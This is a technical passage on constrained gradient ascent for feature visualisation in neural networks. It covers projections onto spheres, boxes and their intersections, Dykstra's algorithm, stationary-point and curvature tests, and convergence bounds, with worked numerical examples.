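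These numbers mean little without the size of the input. Dividing ρ by √n gives the RMS value per pixel. The videos have 36 × 64 pixels and 40 frames, or 92,160 values, so a norm of 50 is an RMS value of about 0.16, while a norm of 1 on a 28 × 28 image is 0.036. RMS values are comparable only if the inputs use the same brightness scale.

Researchers usually set ρ to the average norm of the data, as both Erhan and colleagues and Berkes and Wiskott did. The V1 and V4 norms instead match those of an earlier screening procedure, to keep contrast consistent across the analyses. This seems sensible whenever a researcher wants to compare the activation of a constructed image with that of a photograph, because a constructed image with twice the norm may produce a higher activation through contrast alone.

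If the radius ρ is too small, a ReLU neuron can output zero for every permitted image. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights w with ‖w‖ = 2 and a bias of −3. On the unit sphere, its weighted sum plus bias is at most 2 − 3 = −1, so its output is always zero and every permitted image is an equally good maximum. With ρ = 2, the highest value is 1, and only one image attains it. Paria and colleagues remark that a ReLU unit can have several solutions. For a first-layer neuron with non-zero weights, this happens only when the output is zero on the whole sphere, so a large enough radius, or using the pre-activation as the objective, makes the solution unique.

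The radius can also change the pattern itself. Berkes and Wiskott's exact solution for their quadratic model shows how the best input moves from the linear filter b to the leading eigenvector of H as the radius grows. The best input of norm r satisfies

x = (λI − H)⁻¹b,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number between μ₁, the largest eigenvalue of H, and μ₁ + ‖b‖/r. The norm of x falls steadily as λ rises, so a program can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the interval. For two pixels, let H have 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let b = (0.1, 1). The leading eigenvector is then (1, 0).

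| r | λ | Best input divided by r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.06 | (0.110, 0.994) |
| 1 | 1.186 | (0.538, 0.843) |
| 10 | 1.010 | (0.995, 0.099) |

At r = 0.1 the solution is almost entirely the second pixel, and at r = 10 it is almost entirely the first. Neither image is wrong, but a researcher who saw only one would describe the neuron differently depending on which it was. It therefore helps to run the loop at two or three radii to see whether the pattern holds.

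Berkes and Wiskott raise a further problem. A fixed norm limits the energy of the image, whereas physiologists sometimes fix the contrast, meaning the strength of a grating's stripes. (This differs from the RMS contrast over the whole image, which for a mean of zero is the norm divided by √n.) An experimenter who fixes the contrast can extend a grating over a larger area without dimming it, but at fixed energy a grating that covers four times the area must have half the contrast. The best stimulus may therefore differ between the two constraints.

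The choice of constraint changes the best image for a neuron that computes a weighted sum of pixels, with striped weights that fade towards the edges. Under a fixed norm, the best image is proportional to the weights, so its stripes fade too. If each pixel can instead take any value from −a to a, the best image has every pixel at a or −a, according to the sign of its weight, so the stripes are at full strength even where the neuron hardly responds. Anyone comparing the best image with a physiologist's preferred grating should take this into account. Berkes and Wiskott kept to fixed energy partly because fixed contrast is harder to handle analytically.

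### Two constraints at once

A researcher may want both a fixed norm and pixel values that a screen can show. Applying one projection after the other gives a result that depends on the order and may not be the nearest permitted point.

Suppose y = (3, 0.5) and the permitted points are those in both the box [0, 1]² and the unit disc. Clipping y to the box gives (1, 0.5), and rescaling that to unit length gives (0.894, 0.447). The nearest permitted point to y is (0.986, 0.164), which rescaling alone gives. It is 2.04 from y, while the point reached by clipping first is 2.11 from y. The distances are similar, but clipping first makes the second pixel's value almost three times as large.

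Rescaling first can also miss the nearest point. For y = (2, −2), rescaling gives (0.707, −0.707), and clipping then gives (0.707, 0). Clipping first gives (1, 0), which already lies in the disc and is the nearest point here.

The common combination of non-negative pixels and a ball around zero has a simple exact projection. The images without negative pixels form a convex cone, a convex set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020), in *On Dykstra's algorithm*, prove that projecting onto a closed convex cone and then onto a ball around zero always gives the nearest point in their intersection, and that the reverse order does not always do so. The program should therefore set negative pixels to zero first and rescale afterwards. This gives the exact projection in both examples, because no pixel in the unit disc can exceed 1, which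 makes the upper bound of the box redundant. For real images ρ is usually much larger than 1, so the upper bound matters.

The general approach is alternating projections, which means projecting onto A, then onto B, then onto A again, and so on. If A and B are closed convex sets with at least one point in common, this converges to a point in both, though not necessarily the nearest one. In the example with (3, 0.5), clipping and rescaling lead to (0.894, 0.447), which is already in both sets, so the procedure stops there. If both sets are flat, the procedure does converge to the nearest point, by a classical result of von Neumann. For example, it would find the nearest image that has a given mean and is zero outside a given region.

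**Dykstra's algorithm.** Dykstra's algorithm adds a memory to each projection. It starts with b = y and p = q = 0, and repeats

a = P_A(b + p), then p ← b + p − a,

b ← P_B(a + q), then q ← (a + q) − (new b).

The update of p uses the value of b from the previous iteration. The vector p holds what the last projection onto A removed, and the algorithm adds it back before projecting onto A again. The vector q does the same for B. The algorithm can therefore undo an early projection that moved the point too far. If A and B are closed convex sets with a common point, a and b both converge to the point in their intersection nearest to y.

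With the box as A and the disc as B, the first three values of b in the example are (0.894, 0.447), (0.911, 0.412) and (0.922, 0.386). Clipping initially removes 2 from the first pixel, and the algorithm adds this back gradually, so it needs just over 70 rounds to reach (0.986, 0.164). With the disc as A, it gets there in one round. The order no longer affects the final answer, but it can greatly change the number of rounds needed.

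Dykstra's algorithm can stall before it converges. Bauschke and colleagues analyse a line that crosses the square [−1, 1]² and give a formula for how long b stays at a corner. For the line through (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the starting point (−10, 11), b stays at (−1, 1) for 19 rounds before it moves towards the correct answer, (0, 1). From (−100, 101), it stays there for 199 rounds. A program that stops when b no longer changes would return (−1, 1), which is not on the line. Checking whether a and b coincide is safer, because Bauschke and colleagues prove that two successive points can be equal only at the nearest permitted point.

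*Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (2025) presents a modified version of the algorithm that avoids the delay. On a box and a line where the ordinary algorithm stalls until round 16, the modified version detects the stall in round 2, calculates that it will last 14 rounds, and skips them. Long stalls are probably less common in feature visualisation, because the point y starts close to C when η is small.

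**A shortcut for ball and box.** If the box includes zero, the nearest point in both sets has the form

clip(t·y) for some t between 0 and 1.

If clip(y) has a norm of at most ρ, then t = 1. Otherwise t is the number that brings the norm of clip(ty) to exactly ρ, and bisection can find it. With ρ = 1.1 in place of 1, the nearest point to (3, 0.5) is (1, 0.458), with t = 0.917. Clipping and then rescaling gives (0.984, 0.492), and rescaling and then clipping gives (1, 0.181), neither of which is as close. *Path Finding I* (2013), a paper on linear programming, gives a related direct algorithm, which ignores the box at first and returns the result if no pixel breaks its bounds. The total work in its parallel version is almost proportional to the number of pixels.

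Dykstra's algorithm remains useful for combinations of constraints that have no simpler projection method, and it can handle large inputs. *Machine Learning Optimization Algorithms & Portfolio Allocation* reports that, in a test with two linear constraints, it processed 10 million variables in the time a standard quadratic-programming solver took for 12,500. Its convergence guarantee requires convex sets, so it does not cover a sphere or fixed Fourier magnitudes.

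### Whether the picture needs valid pixel values

Erhan and colleagues fixed only the norm, so their pictures could contain pixel values that no training image had. They report in a footnote that also keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 for MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, "produced worse results". They did not consider the restriction necessary because they were looking for something like a filter, which need not be a valid input.

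Restricting pixels to values between 0 and 1 can hide which pixels inhibit a neuron. For a neuron that computes a weighted sum with weights (3, 0, −2), the best image on a sphere is proportional to the weights. Under the 0-to-1 restriction, the best image has zeros in the second and third positions, so a pixel that the neuron ignores looks the same as one that inhibits it. For digits on a black background, the image would not show where ink lowers the neuron's activation.

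This may be why their results got worse, but the footnote does not explain how they enforced the range or how the pictures were worse. A poor combination of clipping and rescaling could have contributed. The choice also depends on the purpose. An image shown to an animal has to stay within the display's range, so *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* describes clipping each colour channel to the range of the training movie as well as limiting the norm.

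### Blurring has no constraint set

Many programs blur the image slightly after each gradient step. The blur is not a projection, because it is not defined by a set of permitted images, though like a projection it makes the result of the gradient step less extreme.

A projection leaves every point of C where it is, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. A typical blur is not a projection, because blurring an image twice makes it blurrier than blurring it once. Such a blur multiplies the coefficient of each wave by a factor β, which is 1 for the uniform part of the image and smaller for finer waves. If β = 0.9 for some wave, ten rounds of blurring without a gradient step leave 35% of its coefficient. The blur leaves only uniform images unchanged, and that set is too restrictive to be a useful constraint on the search.

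Blurring acts as a penalty instead. The loop stands still when the blur removes exactly what the gradient adds. If X and G are the coefficients of the image and the gradient for one wave, this means X = β(X + ηG), or

G = X(1 − β)/(βη).

The same equation describes a stationary point of f minus a penalty of (1 − β)/(2βη) times the squared magnitude of X, summed over all waves. Finer waves have a smaller β, so they are penalised more. Halving the step size η doubles the penalty. Changing η therefore changes the problem being solved, whereas with a true projection it may change the route and the local maximum reached but not the problem. A paper that reports the blur but not the step size does not fully specify its objective.

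A sharp frequency cut-off would be a projection, because setting all waves above a certain frequency to zero gives the nearest image without those waves. Applying the cut-off again changes nothing.

Ding and colleagues blur the gradient rather than the image. This avoids the repeated loss of detail, but it still affects the result on a sphere. For a neuron that computes a weighted sum with weights w, the gradient is w in every round, so the loop approaches a blurred copy of w, rescaled to norm ρ. This image is smoother than w, and its activation is below the maximum the constraint allows.

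## Where the loop comes to rest

The loop stands still at x when a full round returns x unchanged:

x = P(x + ηg).

The gradient doesn't have to be zero at such a point. In the earlier example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ on the unit circle, the gradient is still (3, 4) at the maximum, (0.6, 0.8). With η = 1, the step from there leads to (3.6, 4.8), and rescaling leads back to (0.6, 0.8), so a program that stops only when the gradient is zero would run forever.

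### The condition on each set

**Sphere.** Rescaling returns x + ηg to x only if x + ηg is a positive multiple of x. The gradient must therefore be parallel to x:

g = λx, with 1 + ηλ > 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ equals g·x/ρ². If λ is positive, the gradient points outward and x is a resting point for every step size. If λ is negative, the gradient points towards the centre, and a step longer than the radius passes it, so rescaling gives −x instead of x. Vu and Raich (2021), in *On Asymptotic Linear Convergence of Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Least Squares*, derive both parts of the condition for minimisation on the unit sphere, where the signs are reversed.

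In a ReLU network without biases, g·x equals f(x), so λ = f(x)/ρ², which is positive whenever the unit is active. The finished image x then equals the gradient g rescaled to norm ρ. One can check a finished image by computing the gradient once more, rescaling it, and comparing the result with the image.

The multiplier also measures how much the limit costs. If the radius grows slightly, the best activation changes by λρ times the increase.

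When the constraint set is a ball, a point x inside it can be a resting point only if the gradient g is zero, because a short enough step from x needs no projection. On the edge, g must be zero or point straight outward, so g = λx with λ ≥ 0. An inward gradient would move x into the interior, where the projection would leave it.

The sign of λ therefore explains why a ball and a sphere can have different optima. Take f(x) = −½‖x − (0.5, 0)‖², which is highest at (0.5, 0). At (1, 0) the gradient is (−0.5, 0), so λ = −0.5. On the unit circle, (1, 0) is the maximum, and it is a resting point for any η below 2. In the unit disc with η = 0.5, the loop moves from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0), then to (0.625, 0), and on towards (0.5, 0), where the gradient is zero.

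(On the circle, being a resting point is not enough to attract the loop. For η between 4/3 and 2, the loop stays at (1, 0) if it starts exactly there, but from any nearby point it overshoots by more in each round.)

**Box.** Clipping acts on each pixel separately, so the loop comes to rest when every pixel meets its own condition, which doesn't depend on the step size. The derivative must be zero for a pixel strictly between its bounds, zero or more for a pixel at its upper bound, and zero or less for a pixel at its lower bound.

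The same reasoning covers the other sets with simple projections:

| Constraint set | Condition for x to be a resting point |
|---|---|
| Fixed mean m and contrast | g minus its own mean equals λ(x − m) |
| Ball around an image c | g = 0, or x is on the edge and g = λ(x − c) with λ ≥ 0 |
| Fixed Fourier magnitudes | For each wave, the coefficient of g is a real multiple of the coefficient of x |

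With fixed Fourier magnitudes, every wave has its own multiplier. *On Local Linear Convergence of Projected Gradient Descent for Unit-Modulus Least Squares* (2022) studies a problem with the same structure, in which each complex number lies on its own circle and has its own multiplier. As on the sphere, the loop can rest at a point with a negative multiplier only if η is small enough.

*Gradient projection and conditional gradient methods for constrained nonconvex minimization* (Balashov, Polyak and Tremba, 2019) uses one geometric condition for a wide class of sets. For maximisation, the gradient g must be a normal direction at x, meaning that a point slightly away from x in that direction projects back to x. The normal directions at x form a single line on a circle but fill a quadrant at the corner (1, 1) of a box, so the loop stays at that corner whether the gradient is (3, 4) or (0.1,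 9). On the unit circle, the images that maximise weighted sums with these gradients would be quite different.

### The gradient mapping

The gradient mapping measures how far a point is from satisfying the resting condition:

G = (P(x + ηg) − x)/η.

G is the change in the image over one round, divided by the step size, so it is zero exactly where the loop leaves the image unchanged. Without a constraint, the projection P changes nothing and G equals the gradient g.

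Suppose a pixel is at 0.95, its upper bound is 1 and its derivative is 1. With η = 0.01 the pixel moves to 0.96, so its entry in G is 1, the same as the derivative. With η = 0.1, clipping stops the pixel at 1 and the entry is 0.5. Once the pixel is at 1, the entry is 0.

On a sphere, G approaches the tangential gradient as η shrinks. For f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ at (1, 0), the tangential gradient has length 4. The length of G is 0.77 at η = 1, 2.97 at η = 0.1 and 3.88 at η = 0.01. A value of G therefore means little without the step size, so any stopping threshold on G has to take η into account.

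Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, call this quantity the projected gradient and prove that it is zero at some point in C if C is convex, closed and bounded and f is smooth. One round of the loop is a continuous map from C into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unmoved. The argument fails on a circle, because a rotation is continuous and moves every point. But a smooth f still has a maximum at some point x on the circle, and its gradient there must be parallel to x.

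Hazan and colleagues also show that G is never longer than g on a convex set, but on a sphere it can be almost twice as long. If x = (1, 0), g = (−1.01, 0) and η = 1, the step leads to (−0.01, 0), which projects to (−1, 0), so the image moves a distance of 2.

### Telling maxima from saddles and minima

A zero of G can be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle, where f rises in some directions and falls in others. Telling them apart requires second derivatives. On a sphere, the second derivatives of f alone can give the wrong answer, because a straight line from x leaves the sphere.

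Berkes and Wiskott therefore measure the curvature along great circles, the paths on a sphere that bend no more than they must. Let w be a direction of length 1 at right angles to x. The great circle through x in this direction is

φ(t) = cos(t/ρ) x + sin(t/ρ) ρw,

where t is the distance travelled. At t = 0 the path has velocity w and acceleration −x/ρ², towards the centre. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x, the chain rule gives

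curvature = wᵀHw + g·(−x/ρ²) = wᵀHw − λ.

The term wᵀHw is the curvature of f along a straight line in direction w. The term −λ comes from the bending of the sphere. The path curves inward, which lowers the activation when the gradient points outward.

A stationary point x is therefore a strict local maximum if wᵀHw is below λ for every tangential direction w, a local minimum if it is above λ for every w, and a saddle if it is above λ for some w and below it for others. If the largest value equals λ, the test is inconclusive.

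A weighted sum has no curvature of its own (H = 0), so the curvature comes entirely from the sphere and is −λ in every direction along it. In the example with weights (3, 4), λ = 5 at (0.6, 0.8), so the curvature is −5 and the point is a maximum. At (−0.6, −0.8), λ = −5, so the curvature is 5 and the point is a minimum.

A ReLU network is also a weighted sum plus a constant on each region of inputs where the same neurons are active. A stationary point inside such a region is a strict local maximum if λ > 0 and a strict local minimum if λ < 0. Saddles with a non-zero gradient can occur only at the boundaries between regions. But the regions may be tiny, so such a local maximum may not be the best image even among those nearby.

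In a smooth network H matters, but it is too large to write down. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so H has about 23 billion entries. A program can still estimate Hw for one direction w by subtracting the gradient at x from the gradient at x + εw and dividing by the small number ε. Repeated products of this kind can find the direction in which the activation curves upward most.

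**When the test is undecided.** Song, Xia and Zheng (2022), in *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method*, give an example in which the loop stops at a saddle from many different starts. With the sign changed for maximisation, it is

f(x) = 6.5x₁² − 6.5x₂² + 1.479x₁ − 20.450x₂

on the unit disc. The best point is (0.687, −0.726), with an activation of about 15.5. At the saddle (−5/13, −12/13) the activation is about 13.7, and both λ and wᵀHw are 9.15, so the curvature along the edge is zero. On a walk along the edge, the activation rises, levels off at the saddle and then rises again. A run that climbs from the lower side stops where the activation levels off.

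Song and colleagues ran the loop from 200 random points. Every run ended at either the maximum or the saddle, and the starts that led to the saddle filled a region of the disc, not just a thin curve. But the example depends on its exact coefficients. A small change would usually either remove the level point or turn it into a true local maximum with a minimum beside it.

Berkes and Wiskott also used the curvature to look for invariances, the changes to the best image that lower the response least. One of their model neurons has leading eigenvalues of 6.56 and 6.54, and the two eigenvectors are striped patterns offset by a quarter of a cycle. If we ignore the neuron's small linear term, the curvature from the leading eigenvector towards the other is almost zero (6.54 − 6.56 = −0.02). Turning the best image by 90° in this direction keeps 99.6% of the maximum response, whereas a change in the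 stripes' orientation lowers the response below 80% at 55°.

On such a ridge the tangential gradient is very small, so separate runs could stop at different stripe positions and all appear to have converged. We could then learn much more about the neuron from the orientation of the stripes in one picture than from their position, which would reveal little.

### An exact test for quadratic neurons

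The second-order test can show that a point is a local maximum, but not whether it is the global one. For Berkes and Wiskott's quadratic neurons, with q(x) = ½xᵀHx + bᵀx + c, the value of λ is enough to determine whether the maximum is global.

The gradient is Hx + b, so the resting condition on the sphere is Hx + b = λx. Solving it for x gives the earlier formula, x = (λI − H)⁻¹b, which divides the component of b along eigenvector i by λ − μᵢ, where μᵢ is the eigenvalue. When λ is just above the largest eigenvalue μ₁, the leading pattern is strongly amplified. Several values of λ can give an image of the right norm, and each gives a stationary point. The best image is the one with

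λ ≥ μ₁.

To see why, compare a stationary point x with any other point z on the same sphere, and let d = z − x. Since x and z have the same norm, x·d = −½‖d‖². Expanding q around x then gives

q(z) − q(x) = λx·d + ½dᵀHd = ½dᵀ(H − λI)d.

If λ is at least μ₁, no eigenvalue of H − λI is positive, so the right-hand side is never positive and no z on the sphere gives a higher objective value than x. This holds over the whole sphere, not just near x, because a quadratic has no terms beyond the second order.

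If λ is below μ₁, some other point on the sphere has a higher activation. Let v be the unit leading eigenvector. Reversing the component of x along v gives a point on the sphere whose activation is higher by 2(x·v)²(μ₁ − λ). If x has no component along v, v is a tangential direction in which the activation curves upward, so x is not even a local maximum.

*Sequential subspace methods on Stiefel manifold optimization* (2024) gives the matching bound for minimisation, with the smallest eigenvalue in place of the largest, and credits it to Sorensen. Song and colleagues state the test for a ball, where λ must also be at least zero, and add that a quadratic in a ball has at most one local optimum that is not global. The same holds on a sphere, because adding a multiple of ‖x‖² to q changes every value there by the same amount. *On local minimizers of generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021)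 shows that at a local optimum that is not global, the shifted matrix has exactly one eigenvalue of the wrong sign, so λ lies between the two largest eigenvalues of H.

The box has no comparable limit. For n pixels between −1 and 1, let f be the sum of xᵢ² + 0.1xᵢ over all pixels. At every corner, each pixel's derivative points out of the box, so all 2ⁿ corners are local maxima. Only the corner with every pixel at 1 is the global maximum.

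The bisection search for λ can fail if b has no component along the leading eigenvector. Let H be diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and let b = (0, 0.5). For λ above 3, the formula gives an image of norm 0.5/(λ − 1), which is always less than 0.25 and so never reaches the required norm of 1. The solution has λ = 3 exactly, and the program has to add enough of the leading eigenvector to bring the norm up to 1. It can add the eigenvector with either sign, so there are two equally good images, (0.968, 0.25) and (−0.968, 0.25).

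### A worked example with two maxima

Keep the same H but let b = (0.5, 0), and let C be the unit circle. At angle θ the image is (cos θ, sin θ), and the activation is

f = ½ + cos²θ + 0.5 cos θ.

The gradient is (3x₁ + 0.5, x₂). It is parallel to x if x₂ = 0, which gives 0° and 180°. If x₂ is not zero, the second component requires λ = 1, and the first then gives 3x₁ + 0.5 = x₁, so x₁ = −0.25 and θ = ±104.5°.

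| θ | x | Activation | λ | wᵀHw | Curvature | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1 | −2.5 | Global maximum |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 | Local maximum |
| ±104.5° | (−0.25, ±0.968) | 0.4375 | 1 | 2.875 | 1.875 | Minima |

The second-order test does not distinguish 0° from 180°. The λ test does, because λ is above the largest eigenvalue, 3, at 0° and below it at 180°. Reversing the first component of (−1, 0) gives (1, 0), and the predicted gain of 2 × 1 × (3 − 2.5) = 1 equals the difference between the two activations.

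The minima separate the basins of attraction. Every start between −104.5° and 104.5° leads to the better maximum, and every other start, except the two minima, leads to the worse one. The better maximum's basin covers 209° of the circle, so 58% of uniformly random starts reach it. This share doesn't depend on the step size, because each round of the loop keeps the angles in order and never carries a point across a minimum.

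With η = 0.5, a run from 100° moves to 97.1°, 92.3°, 84.3° and 71.5°, then continues to 0°. A run from 110° moves to 113.2°, 118.1°, 125.0° and 134.0°, then continues to 180°. The start at 110° has a slightly higher activation, 0.446 against 0.443, but leads to the worse result.

With a stronger linear term, the loop reaches the better maximum from more starting points. If b = (β, 0), the two maxima have activations 1.5 + β and 1.5 − β, and the minima are where cos θ = −β/2.

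| β | Better maximum | Other maximum | Starts that reach the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 58.0% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 77.0% |
| 2 | 3.5 | None | 100% |

At β = 0.1, the activations of the two images differ by only 0.2, although one image is the negative of the other. With no linear term, their activations are equal, and each image is reached from half of the starting points on the circle. Balashov and colleagues describe this case in any number of dimensions. Every eigenvector of H is a stationary point, but only the leading one and its negative are optima, and the loop converges to whichever of these two lies in the same half of the sphere as its starting point.

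Song and colleagues found a way to remove the worse maximum altogether. They add a second image y, also weighted by H but without a linear term. For maximisation on the unit sphere, the problem becomes

maximise ½xᵀHx + ½yᵀHy + bᵀx subject to ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² = 1.

At x = (−1, 0) and y = 0, the loop can now move y along the leading eigenvector. The curvature in that direction is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the former local maximum is now a saddle. With a small enough step size, the loop provably reaches the global optimum of the enlarged problem from a random start with probability one. A simple formula then recovers the best x.

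### Why deep networks have no such certificate

The λ test works because H is the same everywhere, so the derivatives at x determine the activation at every other point. In a deep network, the derivatives at x describe only the neighbourhood of x. An image on the far side of the sphere may activate neurons that are inactive at x and so contribute nothing to g or H there.

The two-pixel network from the earlier section on the gradient step is small enough to check completely. For each combination of active and inactive hidden neurons, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and the image that maximises this sum is its gradient rescaled to a norm of 1.12. In all three cases with a non-zero gradient, that image produces the assumed combination.

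| h₁ | h₂ | Gradient | Best image | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | (4, −5) | (0.70, −0.87) | 7.16 |
| Inactive | Active | (2, −6) | (0.35, −1.06) | 7.07 |
| Active | Inactive | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2.50 |
| Inactive | Inactive | (0, 0) | None | 0 |

Both hidden neurons have positive weights in f, so the slope along the circle only jumps upward at a kink, and the global maximum can't lie there. The best activation is therefore 7.16. But the second-order test accepts all three images, including the one with an activation of 2.50. λ doesn't show whether an image is the global maximum either, since it is just f(x)/ρ² in this network and there is no known eigenvalue to compare it with.

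This check needs up to 2ᵏ cases for k hidden neurons, or more than 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. ResNet18 has over two million ReLU outputs for a single image. Many combinations of active neurons never occur, and better search methods can skip others, but no known shortcut works for every network.

Hazan and colleagues note that finding the global optimum of a general non-convex function is NP-hard, even over a convex set. They also describe a function on an n-dimensional cube whose gradient is the same everywhere except near one hidden valley. A method that only evaluates the function and its gradient needs exponentially many evaluations in n to find the valley. Reversing the sign turns the valley into a peak, and the loop would follow the constant gradient to a corner of the cube and rest there with G = 0. Trained networks may be much easier to optimise than this function, but we can't tell that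 from G = 0.

Nearly linear functions are the one exception. Balashov and colleagues prove that f has only two stationary points on the unit sphere, its maximum and its minimum, if the gradient at the centre is longer than 2L, where L is the smoothness constant. For a sphere of radius ρ, the condition becomes ‖g(0)‖ > 2Lρ, so a small enough radius guarantees a single maximum whenever f is smooth and the gradient at the centre is nonzero.

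In the example with H and b = (0.5, 0), L is 3 and the guarantee holds for radii below 0.083. The second maximum appears only above 0.25, so even with two pixels the guarantee covers only about a third of the radii that are safe. A ReLU network has no finite L across its kinks. Smooth networks can have one, but the known bounds tend to grow with every layer, so the guaranteed radius is probably far smaller than the norm of a photograph.

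## What is proved about convergence

The resting condition describes where the loop can stop, but not whether a run reaches such a point or how long it takes. The standard proof begins with a lower bound on how much the activation rises in one round.

### The ascent inequality

Suppose that f has a smoothness constant L, so its gradient changes between two points by at most L times their distance. For any change d to the image, f then falls short of its linear estimate by at most (L/2)‖d‖²:

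f(x + d) ≥ f(x) + g·d − (L/2)‖d‖².

One round changes the image by x′ − x, where x′ = P(y) and y = x + ηg, so the next task is to find a lower bound on g·(x′ − x). If C is convex, the lines from x′ to y and from x′ to x meet at an angle of at least 90°. At a smaller angle, a point slightly further along the line towards x would be closer to y than x′ is. In symbols,

(y − x′)·(x − x′) ≤ 0.

Substituting y = x + ηg gives g·(x′ − x) ≥ ‖x′ − x‖²/η, and therefore

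f(x′) − f(x) ≥ (1/η − L/2)‖x′ − x‖².

If η is below 2/L, the activation rises in every round that moves the image. In the earlier one-pixel example, f(x) = −5(x − 0.3)², L is 10, so the limit on η is 0.2. The loop reached the peak with η = 0.1 and cycled forever with η = 0.3.

An approximate projection weakens the bound only slightly. *Denoising as Projection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the projection with a neural network trained to remove noise from images, and proves a version of the inequality with error terms. If the approximate point lies in C and is within distance E of the true projection, the guaranteed gain falls by at most ME + LE², where M is the largest gradient norm on C.

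The angle argument fails on a sphere, because the straight line from x′ to x leaves it. For a general closed set, we know only that x′ is at least as close to y as x is. Expanding ‖x′ − y‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖² gives half the previous bound on g·(x′ − x), so

f(x′) − f(x) ≥ (1/(2η) − L/2)‖x′ − x‖²,

and the safe range shrinks to η below 1/L.

For a sphere of radius ρ we can calculate the product exactly:

g·(x′ − x) = (1 + ‖y‖/ρ)/(2η) × ‖x′ − x‖².

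If the gradient has no inward part, the step ends on or outside the sphere (‖y‖ ≥ ρ), so the limit of 2/L applies again. Smaller steps are needed only when the gradient points inward. The earlier example f(x) = −½‖x − (0.5, 0)‖² has L = 1 and an inward gradient at (1, 0), its maximum on the unit circle. With η = 1.5, which is below 2/L, a run that starts at 10° moves to −18.6° and then to 30.0°, and the activation falls from −0.133 to −0.151 and then to −0.192. In the unit disc, which is convex, the same step size halves the distance to the peak at (0.5, 0) in every round.

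### How many rounds the bound allows

At η = 1/L, the inequality guarantees a gain of (L/2)‖x′ − x‖² on a convex set. The gradient mapping G is (x′ − x)/η, so this gain equals ‖G‖²/(2L). Let f* be the highest activation in C. The gains over T rounds cannot add up to more than f* − f(x₀), so at least one of the T rounds has

‖G‖² ≤ 2L(f* − f(x₀))/T.

If L = 10, the starting activation is 5 below the maximum, and the target is ‖G‖ = 0.1, this gives T = 2 × 10 × 5/0.01 = 10,000 rounds. On a sphere, the general inequality guarantees the largest gain for a given ‖G‖ at η = 1/(2L), where the gain is at least ‖G‖²/(8L).

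| Target ‖G‖ | Convex set, η = 1/L | Sphere, η = 1/(2L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

Neither column depends on the number of pixels, except through L and the gap.

Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, credits the bound for the projected loop to Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang, and notes that it matches Nesterov's bound for unconstrained gradient descent. Cartis, Gould and Toint showed that the unconstrained rate cannot be improved in general. Their example has its only stationary point at infinity, so it does not show whether the rate can be improved on a bounded set.

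*Broximal Gradient Descent* (Richtárik, Gruntkowska and Li, 2026) gives a recent version of the theorem for a method without projection. For maximisation, the method moves from x to the point of C within a distance t of x that maximises g·z. The paper proves the same bound, 2L(f* − f(x₀))/T, when t is ‖G‖/L. With this t, the two methods make identical moves. The projected point x′ maximises g·z − (L/2)‖z − x‖² over C, so every other point of C that is no further from x than x′ has a lower g·z.

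Zhang and colleagues also prove a 1/T bound for smooth curved sets such as spheres, provided η is at most 1/(50L). They attribute their conservative constants to their update, which moves the image only part of the way to the denoised point in each round.

All these bounds concern the round with the smallest ‖G‖, which need not be the last one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem does not show that the final output is stationary. A small ‖G‖ also does not imply a high activation. In the earlier example with two maxima on the circle, a run that starts at 104° begins half a degree from a minimum. The tangential gradient there has length 0.016, and it grows to more than 1 as the run climbs. A program that stopped early and returned the image with the smallest ‖G‖ so far would return the starting image, which has almost the lowest activation on the circle.

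### Convex objectives rise at every step size

If f is convex, its linear estimate at x never exceeds f itself, so the term with L disappears:

f(x′) − f(x) ≥ ‖x′ − x‖²/η on a convex set, and half of that on any closed set.

If f is convex, the activation cannot fall at any step size, even if f is not smooth. A ReLU network is convex in its input if all the weights after the first layer are zero or positive, as in the two-pixel network with f = h₁ + 2h₂. The result can still be poor, since the loop stops at an activation of 2.5 in that network when 7.16 is possible.

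As η grows without limit on a sphere, the loop becomes x ← ρg/‖g‖. For a convex f, the gain in each round is then at least

ρ‖g‖ − g·x.

Lacoste-Julien calls this quantity the Frank–Wolfe gap, after a method that steps towards the point of C where the linear estimate is highest. The gap needs no step size, and on a ball it is zero exactly at the stationary points. Since the gains add up to at most f* − f(x₀), the smallest gap in T rounds is at most (f* − f(x₀))/T. In a run that starts 5 below the maximum, some round among the first 50 has a gap of at most 0.1, whatever L is. (This is a different target from ‖G‖ = 0.1. When the tangential gradient is small and the radial part is positive, the gap is roughly proportional to the square of the tangential gradient.)

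Journée, Nesterov and colleagues (2008), in *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis*, analyse a gradient method for maximising a convex function over a closed and bounded set. They wanted to find directions that explain much of the variation in a dataset but involve few variables. One of their formulations maximises

Σᵢ max(0, |aᵢ·x| − γ)²

over the unit sphere, where each aᵢ is a column of data and γ is a threshold. This has the form of a small network with filters aᵢ. They report that their algorithms were faster than existing ones on random and gene-expression data. But they prove nothing about the quality of the solution, and they state that even a local maximum is in general out of reach, so they settle for a stationary point.

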